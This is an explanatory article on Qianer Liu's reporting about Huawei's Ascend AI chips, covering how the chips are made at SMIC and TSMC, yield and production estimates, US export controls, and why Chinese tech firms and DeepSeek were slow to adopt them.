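# Qianer Liu's reporting on Huawei's Ascend AI chips and China's effort to replace Nvidia

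## Who Qianer Liu is and what her reporting covers

Qianer Liu is a reporter in Hong Kong who covers semiconductors and artificial intelligence in Asia for The Information, a US subscription news site about technology. Much of her work since 2023 concerns the competition between Huawei and Nvidia to supply AI chips in China. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs a line of AI chips called Ascend. The Chinese government wants the country's technology companies to buy such chips instead of those from Nvidia, the American market leader. US law limits both what Nvidia may sell in China and who may manufacture for Huawei. Liu reports on how Huawei gets its chips made, which Chinese companies buy them, and why others are reluctant to.

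### Career and main articles

Liu once worked at Lazada, an online retailer owned by Alibaba. She was a South China researcher and then a China technology reporter at the Financial Times, according to her profile at The Information, which she joined in 2024. In June 2025 the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), a Hong Kong non-profit that runs annual journalism prizes, gave her its award for young journalists. The judges cited her "unique insights into the tech competition between the U.S. and China," according to SOPA (2025).

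The society also posted four of her 2024 articles in full, so anyone can read them without a subscription. The one that best shows her methods, *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu, 2024), follows brokers who moved banned chips into China through Malaysia and Hong Kong.

Her main articles on Chinese chips appear below. The 2023 article ran in the Financial Times and all the others in The Information.

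| Date | Headline | Co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *How Huawei made a cutting-edge chip in China and surprised the US* | none | The processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phone |
| Spring 2024 | *Huawei Leads Chinese Effort to Compete With Nvidia's AI Chips* | Scott Thurm | Chinese rivals to Nvidia |
| 13 May 2024 | *Chinese Regulators Tell Local Tech Firms to Buy Fewer Nvidia Chips* | none | Official guidance on chip purchases |
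| 12 August 2024 | *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* | none | The gray market in banned chips |
| September 2024 | *ByteDance Steps Up AI Chip Efforts* | Wayne Ma | Chip plans at TikTok's parent company |
| 17 October 2024 | *U.S. Probes TSMC's Dealings With Huawei* | none | A US export-control inquiry |
| 26 November 2024 | *TSMC's Push to Be Tech's Switzerland in Doubt* | none | TSMC between Washington and Beijing |
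| 5 June 2025 | *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Rival Huawei Struggles to Win at Home* | none | Huawei's domestic customers |
| 26 June 2025 | *DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls* | Juro Osawa | Chip supply and a Chinese AI developer |
| 29 August 2025 | *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models* | Juro Osawa | Training on Ascend |
| September 2025 | *Alibaba and Baidu Adopt Their Own AI Chips* | none | In-house chips at two large buyers |
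| 3 April 2026 | *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* | none | Orders for a new Ascend chip |

Through the summer of 2026, she also wrote about the finances of the AI developer DeepSeek with her colleagues Jing Yang and Juro Osawa. Some articles on the same subjects don't name a reporter. The Information credited a December 2025 report on smuggled Nvidia chips at DeepSeek to "The Information Staff," so readers cannot tell whether Liu worked on it.

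### How she gets her information

Most of the people Liu relies on are officials or employees of the companies concerned or their suppliers, and many could lose their jobs by speaking openly. She withholds their names but says how many there are and how they are connected to the event. In the May 2024 article, for instance, "two people who work with the tech giants" described the official guidance, while a figure for chip orders came from four people involved in the sale. These descriptions matter because someone who took part in a purchase can know the quantity, whereas someone "familiar with the matter" may have heard it from a colleague.

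For the smuggling article, Liu interviewed eight smugglers, as well as Nvidia employees, suppliers, authorized distributors, people in the US Commerce Department and policy researchers. The Information also viewed procurement documents and visited a broker's warehouse in Hong Kong that held 600 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The broker, who gave only the name Mike, sold those 4,800 chips for about $230 million, or roughly $48,000 each. A broker in Malaysia who called himself William described a $120 million order for 300 servers of the same kind, or $50,000 a chip. Brokers in different countries gave prices within about 5 percent of each other, which makes the market price believable. The article relies on William's account for the claim that his servers reached China, and the similar prices don't prove it.

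Anonymous sourcing is most reliable for single events, such as an order, an instruction or a meeting. It is less reliable for totals, because a supplier or buyer sees only part of the market, and even less reliable for plans, because companies change them. Five sources may all have taken the same number from one sales presentation. Sources may also have their own reasons to talk. A Huawei supplier gains if orders look large, and an Nvidia employee may hope that news of a strong Chinese rival will persuade the US government to loosen its export rules. Readers who do not know who the sources are cannot allow for these problems.

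Liu gives the companies a chance to respond and publishes their answers. Nvidia disputed one expert's claim that smuggling serves its financial interest, and Dell and Supermicro sent long statements about compliance. More often, a company declines to comment or does not reply, which is no evidence either way. Liu also credits competitors, as when she noted that Reuters first reported a US order to TSMC.

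Readers without a subscription can usually see the headline, the byline and about two paragraphs. These give the main claim and often the number of sources, but they may leave out qualifications to the claim. For example, Liu reports well into the May 2024 article that the authorities were not yet strictly enforcing their guidance, which changes how one reads the opening.

Summaries in other outlets make more of the paywalled material public. Investing.com's *Huawei struggles to break Nvidia's AI chip grip in China* (2025) summarized her June 2025 article. Soon after The Information published *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* in October 2026, the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES ran a summary, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026), which hedged the central claim with "reportedly." These summaries repeat The Information's reporting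 but don't independently confirm it. Confirmation has to come from another source, such as a company filing, a government statement, or a laboratory that takes a chip apart to see who made it.

Liu does not recommend tighter or looser export controls in any of the four full articles, and the opinions in them come from named outsiders such as Gregory Allen of the Wadhwani Center, a Washington research group. She does interpret the news, however. She wrote that the smuggling trade "calls into question the effectiveness of U.S. export control policy," and in April 2026 she called DeepSeek's support for Huawei's latest chips a milestone for Chinese self-sufficiency.

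### The hardware and software in her stories

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it mostly means multiplying those numbers by others and adding up the results. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that do these multiplications at the same time.

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit. Each copy is called a die once it is cut out. The yield is the share of dies or chips that work well enough to sell. The chip a customer buys is a package, which may contain one die or several. Estimates of Huawei's output can differ by half based on whether they count dies or chips alone, since a million good dies make only 500,000 chips if each chip needs two.

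Huawei designs its chips but has depended on a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. SMIC is the largest foundry in mainland China. Export controls keep Chinese chip companies from using Taiwan's TSMC and other foreign foundries, so they depend on domestic producers led by SMIC, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*.

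A chip can only process data as fast as it receives it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up delivery by stacking memory dies next to the processor, inside the same package, and linking the two with a very wide connection. Chinese manufacturers produce little HBM. The research group Epoch AI treats HBM supply as the main limit on Huawei's total computing output, and expects the weaker performance of each chip to start to matter more by 2028.

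In Liu's articles, it often matters whether a customer wants chips for training or for inference. Training sets the model's numbers by repeating a cycle in which the system makes a prediction, measures the error, works out how much each number contributed to it, and adjusts them all slightly. For a large model, thousands of chips share this work and exchange results constantly, so one faulty chip can hold up the rest. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. It skips the adjustment and needs far fewer chips for any one answer, and a fault loses a reply rather than hours of work across a cluster. A chip can therefore be good enough for inference but a poor choice for training. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Huawei has aimed its improved chips at inference.

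Software is a separate obstacle. Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to a kernel, a short program tuned to one type of processor. On Nvidia hardware, those kernels use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which turns them into instructions for the processor. An Ascend chip has a different instruction set and arrangement of arithmetic units and on-chip memory, so it needs kernels built with CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Huawei supplies kernels for common operations, and a standard model may run on Ascend with modest changes. But a company that has written its own CUDA kernels for speed must rewrite them, check that the results still match, and work out why the new version runs slower.

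Chinese chipmakers have tried two remedies. Huawei opened CANN's code to outside developers in August 2025, while rivals such as Cambricon make chips compatible with CUDA, according to the AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025). Huawei has since moved somewhat toward its rivals' approach with its newest chip, which works better with software from Nvidia's ecosystem, according to Capacity's *Huawei AI chip gains orders from ByteDance and Alibaba* (2026).

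### US export controls from 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 the United States added Huawei to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, so American companies needed a license to supply it. Washington said Huawei was a national security risk, which the company denies (Reuters, 2025). Huawei could still order chips from TSMC until 2020, when the US extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. TSMC, which relies heavily on that equipment, stopped taking new orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer.

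The October 2022 controls applied to all of China. The Commerce Department had already written to Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to limit their exports of advanced AI chips, and the controls turned those limits into general rules and added restrictions on chipmaking tools. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that fell just under the thresholds. In October 2023 the department widened the ban to cover them, and Nvidia canceled numerous Chinese orders. Weeks later, Liu recounted, Nvidia released three weaker chips for China. The most important came to be the H20, which had roughly a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but kept fast memory, making it suitable for inference.

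In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips to Chinese clients during an inquiry into whether Huawei had obtained TSMC chips through intermediaries. The Biden administration announced worldwide limits on AI chip exports in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped them in May.

In April 2025 the US began to require a license for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue. But by then Chinese regulators had told companies to stop buying the H20, and Nvidia asked suppliers to suspend production, The Information reported.

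In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule providing for case-by-case review. Selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China remained illegal when Bloomberg published *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) in December 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese demand for the H200 "quite high," but Beijing can keep the chips out even if the US licenses their sale. Tom's Hardware reported that H200 shipments had stalled in regulatory limbo by about May 2026.

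Liu's other 2026 articles on Nvidia follow its attempts to find products that both governments will accept. *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* cited two employees who said the company planned to start shipping small quantities of a chip tailored for Chinese customers by the end of the year, and that several customers had already ordered it. *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* cited two people who said Beijing might let some companies buy a different Nvidia chip, built for high-end professional computers, because Chinese AI firms were short of computing power.

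## How Huawei got its AI chips made, 2023 to 2025

### The phone chip that SMIC made

In November 2023 the Financial Times published Liu's investigation of the Kirin 9000S, the main processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Huawei designed the chip and SMIC made it on a 7-nanometer process, the industry's label for a generation of technology rather than the size of any part. The chip surprised Washington because US controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories from replacing TSMC as Huawei's supplier.

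TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart, found the physical evidence that SMIC made the chip. Hutcheson recounted in *Huawei Strikes Back* that a Mate 60 Pro reached the firm's Ottawa offices less than a week after it went on sale. The team stripped the processor down to the die and recognized features typical of SMIC's manufacturing.

A chip factory prints each layer of a circuit by projecting a pattern of light onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet machines for its most advanced chips. SMIC cannot buy them, so it uses older deep ultraviolet machines and splits the pattern for a single layer across several exposures. Each extra exposure costs money and adds another chance of a defect. SMIC also needed American equipment. Fortune (2024) reported in March that SMIC had made the 7-nanometer chip with tools from Applied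 Materials and Lam Research, two Californian companies.

When TechInsights opened Huawei's next model, the Pura 70, it found a newer SMIC-made processor, the Kirin 9010, according to Fortune (2024). Some experts had thought the earlier phone might be a one-off. The research firm SemiAnalysis had rated SMIC's process highly from the start. It compared a small processor core in the Kirin 9000S with the same core in a Qualcomm chip made on a more advanced Samsung process, and found speed and power use about equal. That comparison shows how well a working chip performs but gives little indication of how many chips SMIC had to throw away.

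Discarded dies are a much bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect and fewer fit on a wafer. A phone processor covers about 100 square millimeters, and a standard wafer has room for roughly 640 of them. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, according to Epoch AI. A wafer has room for only about 80 dies of that size.

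### How TSMC dies ended up in Huawei's chips

TSMC could make large dies more reliably, and it had made the original Ascend 910 before the US cut Huawei off. On 17 October 2024 Liu reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had been making AI or smartphone chips for Huawei in breach of the sanctions. They said the department had contacted TSMC in the preceding weeks and was looking into whether Huawei had placed orders through intermediaries and whether TSMC had vetted its customers properly. The inquiry was at an early stage.

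The next day, TSMC promised in general terms to act if it found a problem (Lim, 2024, *TSMC says it will take 'prompt action to ensure compliance'*). On 21 October it said that it had itself approached the Commerce Department, that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, and that it was "not aware of TSMC being the subject of any investigation."

The reason for its approach came out a day later in Freifeld's (2024) Reuters article, *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding*. TechInsights had taken apart an Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, and found a TSMC die inside. It warned TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the department about two weeks before Freifeld's article. *Huawei sparks new tech war tensions over advanced chip flows*, by Chuang and Li, dates TSMC's discovery to 11 October and adds that TSMC reportedly withheld the customer's name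 from regulators.

TSMC's statement and Liu's report could both be true, because the department could question TSMC about a suspicious order without suspecting the company itself. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) reports that one person told the Financial Times the inquiry would be "related" to TSMC, but that the company would not be its core focus. The department declined to say whether it was investigating.

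Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reported that TSMC had cut off the customer by 24 October. Reuters identified it as Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company whose TSMC-made chip matched the one in Huawei's 910B. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but in January 2025 the US put it on the same trade blacklist as Huawei.

Liu's follow-up of 26 November 2024 helps explain how TSMC could have accepted such an order. US rules required a foundry to collect data on a chip's performance before accepting the order, but a foundry usually cannot measure performance until it has made and tested the chip. TSMC therefore depended on figures from its customers, who could alter or omit them. TSMC executives had complained about this to US officials, according to two people with direct knowledge of the conversation. Liu also reported that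 TSMC had searched employee emails and design documents, cut off several more customers with suspicious orders, and destroyed the wafers they had ordered.

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the research organization RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they probably went to Huawei, according to a Reuters report that Claims Journal carried in April 2025 as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*. Sources told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay more than $1 billion, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. The House Select Committee on China (2026) later cited an unofficial figure from SemiAnalysis that valued the wafers at about $500 million, which would allow a fine of about $1 billion.

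Later evidence has supported most of Liu's October report. Reuters' sources confirmed in April 2025 that the department had been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo. The TechInsights teardown showed that TSMC had made dies for a Huawei AI chip, and the Sophgo orders fit the intermediary theory. Liu's sources also said that the department was looking into whether TSMC had made some of the Mate 60's processors, but evidence so far doesn't support that part, since the processor TechInsights examined came from SMIC. There has been no public decision on whether TSMC broke its duty to vet customers. The committee still called the $1 billion penalty "potential" in August 2026. In February that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) had ranked the Applied Materials settlement as the second-highest penalty the bureau had ever imposed,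 which rules out a billion-dollar TSMC settlement before then.

The case also led the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, to change its rules in January 2025. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that any chip made on a 16-nanometer or more advanced process was a restricted AI chip and needed a license, unless an exception applied. Before that, the committee wrote, a Chinese company or its front could simply lie about a chip's specifications.

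But the license requirement had first appeared in the worldwide limits on AI chip exports that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025. The committee worried that foundries might assume the foundry rule had been dropped too, although it believed TSMC was still complying.

Stricter rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge a design's performance, according to Morales (2026) in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. The rules address the weakness TSMC's executives had described two years earlier. The Straits Times reported in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) that TSMC halted some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below until the customers get US licenses.

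### How many of SMIC's dies worked

The public figures for SMIC's yield on Ascend chips come from reporters other than Liu. In 2024 the Korean newspaper Chosun reported a yield of 20 percent for the 910B. In *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, Tom's Hardware doubted that the true figure was so low, partly because translations of the Korean differed. The report could have meant that four out of five chips were useless, or only that they had some defect. Chipmakers often switch off a faulty section and sell the chip as a slower model, so under the second reading Huawei could have had many more chips to sell.

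In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had reached nearly 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Huawei was aiming for 60 percent, and its Ascend production had become profitable for the first time, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). It isn't clear whether the 40 and 20 percent figures describe the same chip. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, gave the 40 percent figure for the 910C and cited September 2024 reports of 20 percent for the 910C and 50 percent for the 910B.

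A simple model shows why die size has such a large effect. It assumes that defects fall at random and that a single defect ruins a die:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

If the 40 percent yield refers to single dies of 665 square millimeters (6.65 square centimeters), the defect density is −ln(0.40) ÷ 6.65, or about 0.14 defects per square centimeter. At that density, a 400-square-millimeter die would have a yield of about 58 percent, and a 100-square-millimeter phone processor about 87 percent. The same factory could therefore get good yields on phone processors and poor yields on AI chips. Huawei switched to dies of about 400 square millimeters for its 2026 chips, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

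The result depends heavily on what the 40 percent measures. If it is the yield of finished 910C chips, and Huawei packaged the dies in pairs without testing them first, each die would need a yield of only 63 percent, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. The implied defect density would then be about 0.07, half the first estimate. This reading is less likely because chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them, but the published reports do not settle the question.

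Trade reports in early 2025 described the 910C as SMIC-made. In October 2025 TechInsights announced that it had opened several 910C chips and concluded that TSMC had made the dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). If the 40 percent figure included chips with TSMC dies, it would overstate SMIC's performance.

### How many chips Huawei produced in 2025

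On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000," according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, a copy of a Reuters report. He also warned lawmakers against "a false sense of security," according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The Information covered the testimony in a short item that appears on Liu's author page without a byline.

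Three months later, in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark." After the year ended, Tom's Hardware reported in *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* that Huawei had shipped over 812,000 AI chips, about half of all shipments by Chinese suppliers.

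| 2025 figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 or fewer | Kessler, June 2025 | Ascend production capacity |
| 400,000 | Financial Times, relayed by TrendForce, February 2025 | Planned production: 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs |
| 800,000 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Estimated production |
| 805,000 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Forecast for the full year |
| Over 812,000 | Tom's Hardware, 2026 | Chips shipped to Chinese customers |

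The three highest figures are similar, but they may not be independent. Tom's Hardware does not say who counted the 812,000, and research firms often use one another's data.

The stockpile of TSMC dies could account for most of the gap. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. By their figures, the 2025 chips needed about 1.46 million, with two in each of the 653,000 910Cs and one in each of the 152,000 910Bs. The stockpile could have covered all of that, even after Huawei had used some in 2024. Kessler and SemiAnalysis could both be right if Kessler counted only the chips whose dies SMIC could make itself. Huawei could then have built 200,000 chips with SMIC dies and another 600,000 with TSMC dies.

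That would not settle their disagreement about SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though Huawei lacked the memory to finish them all. Rough arithmetic supports their view that Kessler's ceiling was low. At a 40 percent yield, a wafer with 80 large dies produces 32 good ones, so 200,000 910Cs, at two dies each, would take about 12,500 wafers a year, or just over 1,000 a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and Kessler's ceiling would have used little more than 2 percent of that. A lack of advanced production lines doesn't explain such a low number. SMIC may have given Huawei's AI chips little capacity because phone processors were more profitable, or its yield may have been much worse than reported.

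Confusion between dies and chips could explain part of the gap, but at most a factor of two. If the 812,000 were dies and all went into 910Cs, which use two each, Huawei would have shipped 406,000 chips, close to the plan that the Financial Times reported. But nothing in the Tom's Hardware article suggests that its figure refers to dies, and Patel and colleagues clearly counted finished chips.

Timing could matter too, because Huawei could ship chips in 2025 that it had finished in 2024, or finish chips in 2025 from dies that TSMC had made a year or two earlier. A June forecast of capacity would miss both. But the estimates for 2024 also disagree. The Financial Times gave 200,000 chips, and Patel and colleagues gave 507,000. Inventory from earlier years cannot easily explain that gap.

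Kessler did not explain in the quoted testimony how his department reached its number or whether that number included the TSMC dies. The split between SMIC and TSMC dies in the chips Huawei sold is also unknown. TechInsights' teardowns prove that some 910Cs contained TSMC dies, but the company took apart too few to estimate the share among several hundred thousand chips.

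## Why China's largest technology companies held back, 2024 to 2025

### Official advice in 2024

In May 2024 Liu reported in The Information that Chinese officials had spent recent months telling technology companies to buy fewer foreign AI chips and more Chinese ones. The companies included ByteDance, Alibaba, the search engine company Baidu, and WeChat's owner, Tencent.

Some of them had already cut back on Nvidia for their own reasons. After the US banned Nvidia's better chips in October 2023, Alibaba and Tencent told Nvidia they would order far fewer of the weakened replacements than they had planned to order of the original chips. All four companies shifted some orders to Huawei, according to TheFly's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

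Nvidia still supplied most of the market. Epoch AI estimates legal deliveries of Nvidia chips to China in 2024 at about one million, compared with 200,000 Ascend 910Bs from Huawei, the lower of the published estimates for that year. In September, Meyer (2024) reported in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* that Beijing was again urging AI companies to seek other chip suppliers. The companies still preferred Nvidia. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were among the companies behind a wave of new Nvidia orders in 2025.

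### Why the biggest buyers were reluctant

On 5 June 2025 Liu reported in The Information that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were testing Huawei's AI chips but had "yet to order large numbers" of them. Her sources were employees at those companies and at smaller technology firms. The big companies preferred Nvidia's chips even though US restrictions had made them scarce. *Huawei struggles to break Nvidia's AI chip grip in China* relays most of the reasons she gave, and Saleem, in *China's Tech Titans Aren't Buying Huawei Chips Due To Overheating Issues*, adds a few more.

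One reason was that the Ascend 910C overheated in tests by companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. A processor that gets too hot usually slows down or shuts off to prevent damage, which can delay a whole training run. Neither summary gives a failure rate, so the problem could lie in the chip's design or in the cooling at particular data centers.

The tests also showed that Huawei's CANN software lagged behind Nvidia's CUDA. The evidence for this complaint is better because some of it comes from Huawei's own staff. In September 2024 a Huawei researcher told the Financial Times that CANN made Ascend chips "difficult and unstable to use," according to an extract in OODA Loop's *Huawei's bug-ridden software hampers China's efforts to replace Nvidia in AI*. Errors appeared at random, and the documentation was so poor that engineers had to read the source code to find the cause. An engineer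 familiar with Baidu's use of the chips said they crashed frequently.

Even rare crashes are a serious problem in training. If each chip crashes once every 10,000 hours on average, or about every 14 months, a cluster of 5,000 chips will have a crash about every two hours, and each crash can force the whole run to restart from its last saved copy.

Huawei tried to make up for problems with its software by sending engineers to help customers move their training code from CUDA to CANN, according to DevX. The Digital Speaker's *Huawei's AI Chip Dreams Are Bugged, Literally* names Baidu and the Chinese AI company iFlytek among the customers that got on-site help. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia praised the service in Capacity Media's *Huawei's Nvidia alternative AI chips face speed and stability issues*. He attributed much of the difficulty to CANN being relatively new, since Huawei introduced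 it only in 2018. Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006.

Huawei can send engineers to help a large customer, but it cannot send a team to every small developer, so small developers depend on documentation and on other users who have already solved the same problem. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* found that adapters existed for common frameworks such as PyTorch, but that moving to CANN still took effort and CANN's user community was small.

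For a company the size of Alibaba, switching would also mean redesigning data centers and changing how its engineers work. Executives thought Huawei should adapt to their systems instead. This left Huawei with a circular problem, because CANN would improve faster if more developers used it, but its shortcomings discouraged them from doing so. Qingyuan Lin, a semiconductor analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, told The Information that DeepSeek could break the circle by training extensively on Huawei's chips, which would attract other developers, but that it was not doing so.

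To compensate for the weakness of each chip, Huawei built CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend processors. It uses 3.9 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 system, according to Forrester. It also had no built-in support for FP8, a format that halves the memory a model needs by storing each number in 8 bits instead of the more common 16. Huawei offered a translation tool, which Saleem considered a poor substitute.

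Other reasons had little to do with engineering. Most of the large technology companies compete with Huawei, which has its own cloud computing business, and they did not want to depend on a rival for essential equipment. They also had large stocks of Nvidia chips, so they could wait.

Using Huawei's chips also carried legal risk. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that companies using Huawei's advanced AI chips without authorization could face "substantial criminal and administrative penalties." At least one Chinese data center company canceled a tentative order as a result. The warning mattered most to companies with large businesses abroad, such as ByteDance. It was also hard to dismiss because TechInsights had already found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B.

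The customers who bought in quantity were state-owned enterprises and local governments, which generally have less to lose abroad and more reason to please Beijing. Liu's headline, *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Rival Huawei Struggles to Win at Home*, is therefore broader than her finding, which concerns the largest private companies. Huawei clearly found buyers, since it shipped about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 by the higher estimates, although some of those sales may have come after Beijing tightened its rules later in the year.

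The employees Liu spoke to may also have had a motive to emphasize Huawei's faults. Their companies were under pressure to buy Chinese chips, and technical problems were a good excuse for staying with Nvidia.

### Jensen Huang's argument about export controls

Liu opened the June article by contrasting her findings with the warnings of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. At a trade show in Taipei on 21 May 2025, Huang called the export controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years, and that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). A week later he told investors that the policy's assumption that China could not make AI chips was "clearly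 wrong," The Decoder reported.

Huang argues that the controls take Nvidia's chips off the Chinese market, so Chinese companies buy from Huawei instead. Those sales would pay for better chips, the new customers would write software for CANN, and Huawei would eventually become strong enough to compete with Nvidia in other countries. According to eMarketer's *ByteDance, Alibaba told to pause Nvidia chip buys*, Huang told President Trump that selling China a weaker chip such as the H20 would prevent this by keeping the country reliant on American technology.

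Liu found that in June 2025 three of China's largest technology companies were short of Nvidia chips but still had not placed large orders with Huawei. This is evidence against the report in RTHK's *Nvidia boss brands US chip curbs on China as 'failure'* (2025) that the US block had forced Chinese companies to buy from domestic designers such as Huawei. Huawei had even lost at least one order because of the US warning in May.

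Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, also played down the company's chips that month, telling a Communist Party newspaper that the US was overrating them, The Information reported. But China was in trade talks with Washington at the time, so he had good reason to make Huawei look harmless.

The rest of Huang's argument still holds. Su had said in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend sales team had long since hit its target, largely because US restrictions left most customers without a better alternative. Huang was also describing a process that would take years, which a survey of buyers in one month cannot refute. Bernstein later estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and it expected Nvidia's share to fall to about 8 percent in 2026 and Huawei's to rise to about 50 percent, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

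Those figures fit Huang's forecast of a stronger Huawei, but they do not show that US controls were the cause. By 2026 Washington had licensed sales of the H200, but Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the chips its licenses covered, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*.

Liu's May 2024 report suggests that Beijing might have pushed Chinese chips anyway, since officials were discouraging Nvidia purchases while the H20 was still legal to sell. But by then the US had already restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and 2023, and those restrictions may have convinced Beijing that it needed its own supply.

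Huang made the same case to Congress on 1 December 2026, warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market. Nvidia stands to gain from sales to China, where Huang had valued the AI market at $50 billion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, opposes selling China any powerful chips because they could speed up its AI development. The two men disagree partly about which danger is greater. Even if Huang is right that the controls help Huawei, a stronger Huawei might be acceptable if the controls also slow Chinese AI.

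### DeepSeek's attempts to train on Ascend

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. On 26 June, Liu and Juro Osawa reported in The Information that export controls "may have curbed DeepSeek's rise, at least for now," a more cautious claim than the headline, *DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls*. They wrote that a shortage of Nvidia server chips in China could keep customers from adopting DeepSeek's next model, R2, as quickly and widely as they had adopted R1.

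The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* attributed a delay in R2's development to the controls. It also relayed reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with R2's performance, and that cloud providers said Chinese chips could not match Nvidia's for running DeepSeek's models, which relied heavily on features of Nvidia hardware.

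On 14 August, the Financial Times published a different explanation for the delay. Olcott and Wu (2025), in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*, reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend after R1's release. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on the chips and ran into persistent technical problems. Even with a team of Huawei engineers at its office, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept working with Huawei on inference.

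One person told Olcott and Wu that these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned May launch. Another said that labeling the training data had also taken longer than expected. The chip shortage, the failed runs, the slow labeling and Liang's dissatisfaction could all have contributed to the delay.

Two weeks later, on 29 August, Liu and Osawa reported that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei chips, citing three people with knowledge of the effort. The decision covered only smaller models, and DeepSeek still used Nvidia chips for its largest and most powerful ones, according to The Information. A smaller model needs fewer chips, which means fewer crashes and less data to pass between processors, two areas where Ascend users had reported problems. Liu and Osawa called the decision a turning point, but they did not report that DeepSeek had finished training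 a model on Huawei chips.

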